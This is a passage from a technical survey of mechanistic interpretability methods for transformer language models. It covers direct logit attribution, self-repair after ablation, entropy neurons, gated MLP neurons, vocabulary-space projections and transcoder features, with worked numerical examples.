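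For two vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one, far less than in GELU-4L. But this is an average, and the removal is selective. When the researchers split a layer's output into directions according to how the next layer responds, they found that the next layer cancelled many of the strongest directions almost completely and amplified others by about half. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly. They measured vectors in the residual stream, not logits, so their figures don't measure how much of the DLA credit in these models is spurious.

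### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of their Chinchilla model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

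Late MLP layers also responded. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model showed these responses even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables units during training, and an earlier hypothesis was that this might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

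Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from studying whole layers on factual prompts to studying single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

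Many late heads in models from several families showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads with substantial direct contributions, the size of the contribution on a given token was almost useless for predicting the effect of ablating the head there. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model's prediction improved without the head.

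#### Repair by the final norm

Part of this repair needs no later layer at all, because removing a head often shortens the final vector and the norm then enlarges the remaining logits. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and $z$ for the original logit, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta z=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)z+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Take a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.2 and the lost contribution costs 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. A 2 percent change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

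Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of an ablated head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Zero ablation changed the length of the residual stream more than other replacements did. For one head, it raised the correct logit even on tokens where the head's contribution was positive.

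#### Opposition that was already there

Other repair came from neurons that were cancelling part of the head's effect before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. DLA overstates the head's effect because it leaves out this erasure, which the ablation includes. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases studied. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

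In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of release explains self-repair more generally. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

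Ahmad and colleagues changed those neurons by degrees instead of deleting them. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, they set it to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a)$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its normal activation. At $\lambda=0$ its activation no longer differs between the statements, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has the partner's activation. At each setting, they measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as individual neurons' output vectors, contributed to the verdict.

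The measured contributions followed roughly straight lines, $E(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda$, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of those slopes, 52 were negative, meaning the direction contributed more towards the verdict as the neuron's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two others with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output reads as words for truth or falsehood, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes may not hold for other components or tasks.

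On the same scale, ordinary ablation can overshoot the neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the activation to zero then corresponds to $\lambda=-2$. This pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than only removing the evidence for "true".

In these experiments, rescaling by the final norm explained at most 4.5 percent of the response the researchers audited. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30 percent from Rushing and Nanda, because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping an activation for its opposite may not.

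#### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different sources of repair in one account. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Retrieval heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit over "John". Copy-suppression heads respond to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. After ablating retrieval heads, the researchers split the drop $H$ in the lead of "Mary" into four parts:

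$$H=D-R-B-N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, $R$ is the relief from weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final norm. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from other components.

They then ablated retrieval heads with a similar combined contribution in six Pythia models. They repeated the test while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs, so these heads could not respond to the ablation.

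| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Drop in the lead | Drop with the responses held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

Removing the retrieval heads slightly increases the lead in the three smallest models, so ablation alone would make these heads look useless. In the largest model, the lead falls by about two thirds of the contribution removed. When the responding heads are held fixed, the lead falls in every model. The responding heads therefore still protect the answer at 12 billion parameters, although the net repair is much smaller.

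Smaller models also had more suppression to release, about 25 percent of the lead in the 410M model and 5 percent in the 12B model. Logit lens readings fit this difference: in the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong name rises above its final value partway through the layers and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. But this earlier peak disappears when the researchers compare the right name with the average of all other tokens instead, so it isn't a general sign of overconfidence in the middle layers.

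Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on the same task in GPT-2 Small, and seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line with a negative slope. The 0.51 logits from other components in GPT-2 XL don't establish whether real backups exist alongside such opposition, because $B$ is a net sum that would rise equally if a helpful head did more or an opposing head did less. All the scaling evidence comes from one type of sentence, so repair may not decline with model size on other tasks.

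### Effects through the final norm

Erasure and self-repair involve later components that respond to earlier ones. But even for a neuron in the last MLP layer, where only the final norm and the unembedding follow, the direct contribution can leave out most of the neuron's effect on the output. The entropy neurons introduced earlier are the main example.

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding, $W_U=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, finds the directions that entropy neurons write in and that have little direct effect on the logits. The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the stream, and a step of length 1 along $v_i$ changes the logits by a vector of length $\sigma_i$, the matching entry of $\Sigma$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that in GPT-2 Small these values drop almost to zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons'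 output vectors are unusually long even though weight decay penalises long vectors, which suggests that these vectors are useful to the model.

#### The geometry

Suppose the toy model's stream had a third entry that the unembedding ignores. The final state is (4, 1, 0), and a neuron adds (0, 0, 4).

| Final state | Divisor | Lead of "Paris" over "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
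| (4, 1, 0) | 2.38 | 2.52 | 0.92 |
| (4, 1, 4) | 3.32 | 1.81 | 0.84 |

The neuron's output is perpendicular to every token's vector, so its DLA share is zero for every token and every pair of tokens. But the output lengthens the state, so the readable part, (4, 1), is shorter after the norm than it would be without the neuron, though its direction is the same. The frozen-scale split misses this effect because it measures each output only along the token directions.

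The same geometry would explain why entropy neurons need long output vectors. If a neuron's output $c$ is perpendicular to the rest of the state $x$, their sum has length $\sqrt{\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2}$. An output one tenth as long as $x$ makes the state only half a percent longer, and an output as long as $x$ makes it 41 percent longer.

#### What these neurons do

In one experiment, GPT-2 Small processed 100 tokens of text followed by an exact repeat. The model becomes confident during the repeat, and one entropy neuron limits that confidence. Limiting the neuron's activation to its average from the first copy of the text reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong.

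The same study describes token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They affect confidence by moving the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies. DLA can detect them because they write to the logits, but their effect cancels in a comparison between two equally common answers. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens. This moves the output closer to the overall frequencies, because the model otherwise gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants.

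The study found entropy neurons in models up to Llama 2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions share most of these neurons, so the neurons don't account for the difference in confidence between the versions. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that ablating entropy neurons in several models made them switch between answering from the prompt and answering from stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons did. If those answers are the top-ranked tokens, rescaling alone can't explain the switch, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The neurons may also write a little in directions that the unembedding reads, or act through other layers.

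#### Unread directions as a channel between layers

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that a model can also use directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding. Cancedda calls the 5 percent of directions with the unembedding's smallest singular values "dark", or 256 of the 5,120 dimensions in Llama 2 13B. Removing the dark part of certain early MLP outputs greatly increased the model's prediction error.

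They mainly support attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and many heads then put most of their weight on the special token that begins the text. In Llama 2 13B, an early MLP writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at that token. Heads direct their spare attention to this vector, which stays in the residual stream until the last few layers remove it.

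Cancedda tested this by swapping the dark parts of states between prompts at every position except the first, where all prompts have the same state. The swaps did not raise error sharply, whereas removing the dark part at the first token alone did. When a filter kept the dark directions, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Such a vector is almost invisible in the logit lens. Direct logit attribution (DLA) doesn't capture its effect either, because the vector is at the first position and affects the answer only through attention. Accounting for the norm in DLA would reveal an entropy neuron's effect, but not this vector's.

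### Testing what the split proposes

DLA gives every component's share in a single run, so it is a reasonable way to choose candidates. The next step is to ablate each candidate and measure the same logit difference again. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, since a constant vector can favour one answer by accident but not all of them. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it changes the length of the stream the most. Which follow-up test to run depends on how the two measurements disagree.

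| DLA share | Effect of ablation | Likely reason | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | About as large | The component promotes the answer directly | Patch in its output from a prompt with another answer |
| Large | Much smaller | Later components erase its output or compensate for its loss | Ablate again with later components held at their original outputs |
| Small | Large | Later components depend on it, or it acts through the norm | Hold the norm's divisor fixed, then block the paths to later components |
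| Positive | The answer gains | The repair exceeds the loss, or the ablation has a side effect | Use a different replacement value |

When a component has a large share but ablating it has a small effect, the later components' shares in the intact run help show whether they erase its contribution or act as backups. An erasing component already has a share of the opposite sign in that run, while a true backup has little or no share until the ablation. In either case, the small effect is a poor reason to call the original component unimportant.

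A component with a small direct contribution but a large patching effect often supplies information without selecting the answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples contradict each other. Some heads encode the conflict, and later heads resolve it. Patching the earlier heads with activations from a consistent prompt removes the conflict, so the answer changes even though those heads don't select it. The paper therefore uses logit attribution to find the heads that resolve the conflict. When tracing which components select an output, a large patching effect alone is not enough to identify them. Blocking individual paths can show which later component uses the information to favor one token.

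If both measurements are small, the component may still be a backup for another one. Ablating the suspected pair together tests for this.

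## What gated MLP neurons write, and how much of it reads as tokens

An MLP layer's contribution to a logit is a sum over thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of an output vector that is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to that vector once and get a list of tokens for the neuron. How well the list describes the neuron depends on the sign of its activation and on how later layers respond to what it adds.

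### Keys and values

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this way of reading MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), and developed it in a second paper in 2022. They compared the layer to a memory. A neuron's input weights are a key $k_i$, which determines the contexts in which the neuron responds, and its output vector is a value $v_i$. In this notation, the layer's output is

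$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $f$ is the activation function. Attention also adds up vectors in proportion to a matching score, but it computes its keys and values from the text, whereas an MLP's keys and values are learned weights.

Applying the unembedding to one term gives $f(k_i\cdot x)\,W_Uv_i$. The activation $f(k_i\cdot x)$ scales every token's score equally, so the neuron gives the highest scores to the same tokens in every context where the activation is positive.

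*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) summarises early work as finding that the tokens a value promoted agreed with the contexts that triggered its key far more often than chance would predict. Some lists of promoted tokens named a recognisable concept, and others consisted of function words. Even so, many neurons could have lists that make no sense, and later studies tried to measure how many.

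### Why a gated neuron can write with either sign

Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\mathrm{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\big]$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ are the neurons' output vectors. For neuron $j$, the gate projection gives a score $g_j=w^{\mathrm{gate}}_j\cdot x$ and the up projection gives a score $u_j=w^{\mathrm{up}}_j\cdot x$. The neuron's activation is

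$$a_j=\sigma(g_j)\,u_j$$

In SwiGLU, the function is $\sigma(g)=g/(1+e^{-g})$, known as SiLU or Swish. It is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is very negative. For moderately negative $g$, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The up score doesn't go through this function, so it can have any size and either sign. When the gate score is positive and the up score is negative, the activation is negative, and the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector.

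Suppose a neuron has gate weights (1, 0), up weights (0, 1) and output vector (1, −1). With the token vectors from the earlier example, (2, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 2) for "Rome", each unit of the neuron's activation adds 4 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" before the final norm.

| Input | Gate score | Up score | Activation | Change in the lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | +2.92 |
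| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −0.73 | −2.92 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −1.08 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | +1.08 |

The logit lens decodes this output vector as "Paris", but two of the four inputs make the neuron promote "Rome". A negative activation reverses the token ranking, so the lowest-ranked tokens matter as much as the highest.

The two rows with a closed gate matter less when the gate score is further from zero. If the gate weights were five times as large, the activations would be ±4.97 with the gate open and ±0.03 with it closed.

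#### The effective input directions

With two sets of input weights, it is less obvious which inputs activate a neuron strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that at high activations the neuron is approximately bilinear, because $\sigma(g)\approx g$ and so $a\approx gu$. A little algebra then gives

$$gu=\tfrac14\Big[\big((w^{\mathrm{up}}+w^{\mathrm{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2-\big((w^{\mathrm{up}}-w^{\mathrm{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

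The activation is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of the two weight vectors, which is (1, 1) in the example. It is strongly negative when the input lies along their difference, (−1, 1), but only on the side where the gate is open, which is (1, −1).

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each gated neuron as two features. One responds to the sum and adds the output vector, and the other responds to the difference and subtracts that vector.

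#### Signs and scales in the stored weights

Reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its output vector doesn't change what the neuron writes, because the two reversals cancel. Whether a token is at the top or the bottom of a neuron's list therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of sign. Reversing the signs of the gate weights can't be cancelled in this way, because $\sigma$ treats positive and negative scores differently.

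Gemma 2 normalises each layer's output, so the vector to project is the column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ multiplied entry by entry by that norm's learned gain, as Ahmad and colleagues specify. Leaving out the gain can change the ranking of tokens.

### A neuron for "again"

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a tool that sorts a gated neuron's activations by the signs of its two scores. A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows why the sign of the activation matters in practice. Its output vector is close to the token vectors of "again" and a few similar words, while both sets of input weights point roughly the opposite way. The two sets are similar to each other, so one would expect the two scores to have the same sign on most tokens, which would make the activation positive.

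On 20 million tokens of text, the neuron did something else.

| Gate score | Up score | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Typical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Lowers it | The next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | Raises it, usually weakly | "Again" is plausible, as after "once" |
| Either | Positive | About 15% | Depends on the gate | No obvious pattern |

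The token list identifies the word that the neuron affects, but the neuron lowers that word's score on about two thirds of tokens. The clearest cases where it raises the score have a slightly negative gate score. A search for the strongest positive activations would have missed these cases, because those activations belong to the group with no obvious pattern.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), describes the same neuron with the signs of its up weights and output vector reversed. In that description, "again" is at the negative end of the list, and negative activations promote it.

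Negative inputs to Swish and GELU can matter, even though researchers often treat these functions as smooth versions of ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. The "again" neuron is one example, and *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) gives evidence of others. In that paper, removing only the negative inputs to the activation functions of a small group of neurons disrupted the models' handling of grammar. The damage grew as those neurons developed during training.

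### Strengthening or weakening the input

A neuron's output vector can also resemble its input weights. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between the up weights and the output vector of every neuron in 12 gated models. If the similarity is high, the neuron adds more of the direction it responds to, which they call enrichment. If it is strongly negative, the neuron removes that direction, which they call depletion. The gate weights may point along the same direction or add a separate condition, such as whether a verb is likely to come next.

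In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between a direction a neuron responded to and the direction it wrote was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of neurons wrote along a direction they responded to, at a similarity cutoff of 0.5, and the share rose to as much as half in layers 7 to 11. Most of these neurons strengthened that direction only when a separate condition set by the gate was met.

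Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment adds related concepts, such as adding "Dublin" to a state that represents Ireland, and that late depletion removes attributes the next token doesn't need. They haven't tested this by ablation. An output vector that resembles the input weights also may not have exactly the same meaning, since few similarities are close to 1 or −1.

Two perpendicular weight vectors can also detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero with each other, but each has a similarity of about 0.71 with a concept in the direction (1, 1). A neuron that uses one as its gate weights and the other as its up weights responds strongly and positively only when both scores are positive, which is a stricter test than either score alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In one of their examples, both sets of input weights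 respond when "well" is a likely next word, and the neuron promotes "well", most strongly after "Oh".

These case studies don't show how typical such neurons are, because Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons with clear effects on specific tokens, all from the last few layers.

The later paper *Weakening Neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026) uses the same similarity to sort gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones. Oh and colleagues report that the paper compares real pairs of input weights and output vectors with mismatched pairs to show how much similarity would arise by chance.

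### A census of every neuron

Oh and colleagues asked whether training determines which output vector belongs to which input weights, and what each pair does. They trained language models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on web text, with three runs for each size, and compared them with released models such as OLMo-1B and GPT-2. The models they trained for the main analysis use ordinary MLPs with GELU activation, so each neuron has one set of input weights and no gate projection.

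They describe a neuron as a "reader" paired with a "writer". The writer $v$ is the output vector. The reader $\bar u$ is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would most increase the neuron's activation, averaged over a sample of text. The pairing coordinate is their dot product:

$$m=\bar u\cdot v$$

When $m$ is negative, the neuron's output reduces the signal that activated it. Before training, half of the neurons had negative coordinates, as expected by chance. After training, 83.2 percent of neurons in the 405-million-parameter models had negative coordinates. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute coordinates, 98.5 percent did.

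#### Is the pairing learned?

To test the pairing as a whole, the researchers kept every reader and writer but shuffled which went with which. They then compared the layer's Jacobian $J$ with its own transpose:

$$C(J)=\frac{\langle J,J^{\top}\rangle}{\|J\|^2}$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix. Each neuron contributes the product $vu^{\top}$, which is symmetric when its writer $v$ and reader $u$ point in the same or opposite directions. Every trained model scored higher than all of its sampled shuffles, while untrained models scored within the range of their shuffles. In the middle layers, only a third of the symmetry came from neurons' own writer-reader pairs. The rest came from neurons that respond to each other's outputs.

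In another experiment, Oh and colleagues shuffled the writers partway through training and then resumed it. The writers turned back towards the vectors that suited their new readers, while the readers barely moved. When the shuffle came early, the model recovered its original loss before the writers had fully returned, so other pairings can also work.

The pairing also depends on the order of tokens in the training text. In small models trained on the same tokens in random order, the strongest pairs no longer showed a clear tendency toward opposition.

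#### How many neurons move the logits

The census covers every MLP neuron in the three 405-million-parameter models. It records the contexts that activate each neuron, how the neuron's output affects its own reader and the readers in later layers, and how far it moves the next-token logits. A neuron counts as moving the logits if it shifts them by more than a quarter of the gap between the two largest logits.

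| Main effect | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Opposes its own reader and acts through later layers, moving the logits by less than the cut | About seven in ten |
| Moves the logits by more than the cut | About one in twelve |
| Classified by its subject | About one in thirteen |
| Nudges the logits by less than the cut | The rest, roughly one in seven |

Five in six of the neurons that pass the threshold are in the last quarter of the layers. Oh and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary projection describes only one neuron in twelve. The other neurons also have token lists, but those lists are of little use for understanding what the neurons do.

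Reversing the opposed writers shifted the output towards common tokens, so these neurons affect predictions even though most have little individual effect on the logits.

The cut applies to each neuron separately, so the one-in-twelve figure is a poor estimate of how much the MLP layers contribute to the logits. If the two largest logits differ by 4, a neuron has to change that difference by more than 1 to pass. Five neurons that each change it by 0.8 would all fail, but together they could reduce it to zero.

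Predictions seem to involve many small contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists the attention and MLP components that contribute to a token, along with the tokens each one responds to and promotes. In the median case, 53 components accounted for 90 percent of the logit. Ablation showed that 13 were necessary for the prediction, and a separate search found a set of 8 that was enough to reproduce the token. In one prediction of "have", a contributing unit in the last layer ranked that word first. Another, one layer earlier, promoted "make", "raise" and "ask" and ranked "have" 154th.

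Early neurons can also matter for a token without promoting it directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour on a set of prompts. It ties the plural ending "-s" to nine neurons in the first seven layers, and the choice between "there is" and "there are" to nine neurons spread over layers 0 to 29. Judging the first group by token lists alone would ignore the layers between those neurons and the output.

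Later layers don't preserve everything a neuron writes. In the census, after four layers a neuron's contribution had about three fifths of the strength that the residual path alone would predict. After twelve layers, it had about a fifth. This fits the partial erasure that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers.

#### From GELU to gated models

The census shares may not hold for current gated models, because the alignment between a neuron's input and output weights changes differently with depth in the two designs. In the GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, nearly all neurons in the early layers had output weights that opposed their input weights, and strengthening neurons became more common in the second half. Gerstner and Schütze found roughly the opposite order in gated models, with strengthening neurons early and weakening ones at the end. Both findings come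 from comparing the weights directly, so a difference in method doesn't explain the contrast.

The reader of a gated neuron is also harder to define. Differentiating its activation gives

$$\nabla a=\sigma'(g)\,u\,w^{\mathrm{gate}}+\sigma(g)\,w^{\mathrm{up}}$$

The up weights enter with the sign of $\sigma(g)$, which is negative whenever the gate score is. Suppose the gate score is 2 on one token in ten and −1 on the rest. The average of $\sigma(g)$ is then about −0.07, so the up weights have their sign flipped in the averaged reader. A neuron whose weights suggest that it strengthens its input could therefore be classed as weakening by Oh and colleagues' measure, even though it strengthens its input whenever the gate is open.

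### One output vector, several token lists

A neuron's token list may also be unreadable because the neuron promotes several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weight vectors of such neurons into more readable parts without running the model on any text.

Their method relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of values is dominated by a few extremes. For token scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

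$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]$$

Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 3. A vector that gives a high score to one token in 10,000 and zero to the rest has a kurtosis of about 10,000. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

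The method, called ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that has a higher kurtosis but still points in a similar direction:

$$\min_v\;-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vW_U)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

The notation puts the vector to the left of the unembedding. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between making the token list sharper and keeping the direction close to the neuron. After finding one direction, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that dominate it and searches again. Fifty rounds recover most of the original vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

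To test the channels of the gate weights, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write examples that fit the description. A channel passed if these examples activated the neuron more than unrelated ones did. The test covered 100 random neurons from each layer.

| Share of channels that pass | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
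|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best sparse autoencoder baseline | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

Removing a channel from the weights also weakened the neuron's response to the matching inputs but left its other responses in place. The channels therefore carry some information about when neurons activate. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top tokens of the original vector and masks them, did no better than chance on Gemma.

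The pass rates depend on more than the token lists, because the language model that wrote the descriptions received both each channel's top tokens and examples of text that activated it. The tests also used layers where the researchers expected the vocabulary projection to work well.

### Following a feature backwards and forwards

ROTATE still applies the unembedding directly, so it can't show what later layers do with a neuron's output. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) includes those effects. It works mainly with sparse autoencoder features, treating each feature's encoder vector as a key and its decoder vector as a value.

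A small change to a feature's activation moves the residual stream along its value $v$, and each later attention or MLP layer multiplies that change by $I+J$, where $J$ is the layer's own Jacobian. With just two later components, the combined effect is

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)=I+J_1+J_2+J_2J_1$$

The terms on the right represent the direct path, which is all that the logit lens keeps, the path through each component alone, and the path through both in turn. Query Lens keeps the full product over all later components:

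$$s_{\mathrm{value}}=W_U\Big[\prod_{k>l}(I+J^k)\Big]v$$

The key version traces the computation back to the input embedding instead. It estimates, to first order, which replacement for the current input token would most increase the feature's activation. Each candidate's score depends on the difference between its embedding and the current token's, scaled to length 1. Together, the two versions list the tokens that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes.

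In one example from Lee and colleagues, the logit lens returns fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless" for a feature in layer 1. For the same feature, Query Lens returns "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which suggest travel documentaries. Lee and colleagues report similar gains for other features they couldn't interpret with the logit lens, in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

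Query Lens takes derivatives on one reference input, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them. *DV-Lens* (2026) applies this averaging to weights. For each attention and MLP weight matrix, it estimates the average downstream Jacobian over a fixed set of prompts and uses it to give every column a token list. Lists from an average are easier to compare between neurons, but if a neuron promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others, its effects may cancel.

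Like the Jacobian lens, both methods can miss effects that depend on crossing a threshold. Lee and colleagues compare Query Lens with baselines that set a feature to zero or to a higher value and measure the actual change in the logits. These baselines capture threshold effects, but their results depend on the values chosen.

Lee and colleagues also found that different attention and MLP layers respond very differently to the same feature. They propose that each layer responds only to a small subspace of the feature's vector. If so, two features with similar token lists could have different effects inside the model, because later layers respond to parts of their vectors that the lists don't show.

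### Neurons or transcoder features?

Many researchers replace neurons with transcoder features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But many transcoder features match a single neuron, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how much the replacement helps. They kept only the 50 or so most active neurons at each token, counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, and compared the result with transcoders.

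| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better, after training a linear correction | Worse |
| Reproducing the MLP's output vector | Worse | Better |
| Detecting concepts in 113 standard tasks | As good or better for all eight transcoders tested | As good or worse |
| Responding specifically to a two-word phrase | Close to 0% of phrases | 75.6% of phrases |
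| Consistency of the strongest activations | Comparable | Comparable |
| Consistency across weaker activations too | Worse | Better |

The first result depends on the correction. Without it, keeping only the top neurons changed the model's predictions considerably and gave a larger reconstruction error than always predicting the average output. With the correction, the neurons preserved predictions better than the transcoders did, though they still reproduced the output vector less accurately. So some of what transcoders learn to reproduce seems to have little influence on the model's predictions.

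The result for two-word phrases favours transcoders because a wide dictionary can have a feature for a rare phrase, while dense models have far fewer neurons. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, matched 20.1 percent of phrases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature when both its encoder and its decoder closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 percent of feature activations in the two models.

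Even then, the match isn't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active in about a third of the contexts where its neuron was active. This helps explain why features look cleaner, since much of a neuron's inconsistency is in its weaker activations.

The features that match no neuron vary more between training runs, stay closer to their random starting values, and don't reproduce the MLP's response to small changes. They can still represent interpretable concepts, but a circuit built from them needs to be checked on the model itself.

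A neuron feature has nearly the same output direction as its neuron, or nearly the opposite one, so the logit lens gives it a similar token list or a reversed one. In a wide transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, most matched neurons had about two features, typically one for each sign of the activation. So for a neuron like the one for "again", a transcoder could have one feature that promotes the word and another that suppresses it.

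## When readable information and effective information differ

Researchers have compared lens readings with interventions and found some vectors that the lens can read but the model's answer doesn't depend on. They have also found that some answers depend on vectors that decode to nothing sensible.

### Four combinations

Information is readable if a given readout, such as the logit lens, ranks the relevant token near the top. It is effective if adding, removing or replacing it changes the model's output.

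| | Changing it changes the output | Changing it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The lens can read it** | An answer that late layers carry to the output | A vector that later layers erase or outweigh |
| **The lens cannot read it** | A vector that tells later layers what to do | Information the model lacks, or holds but doesn't use on this prompt |

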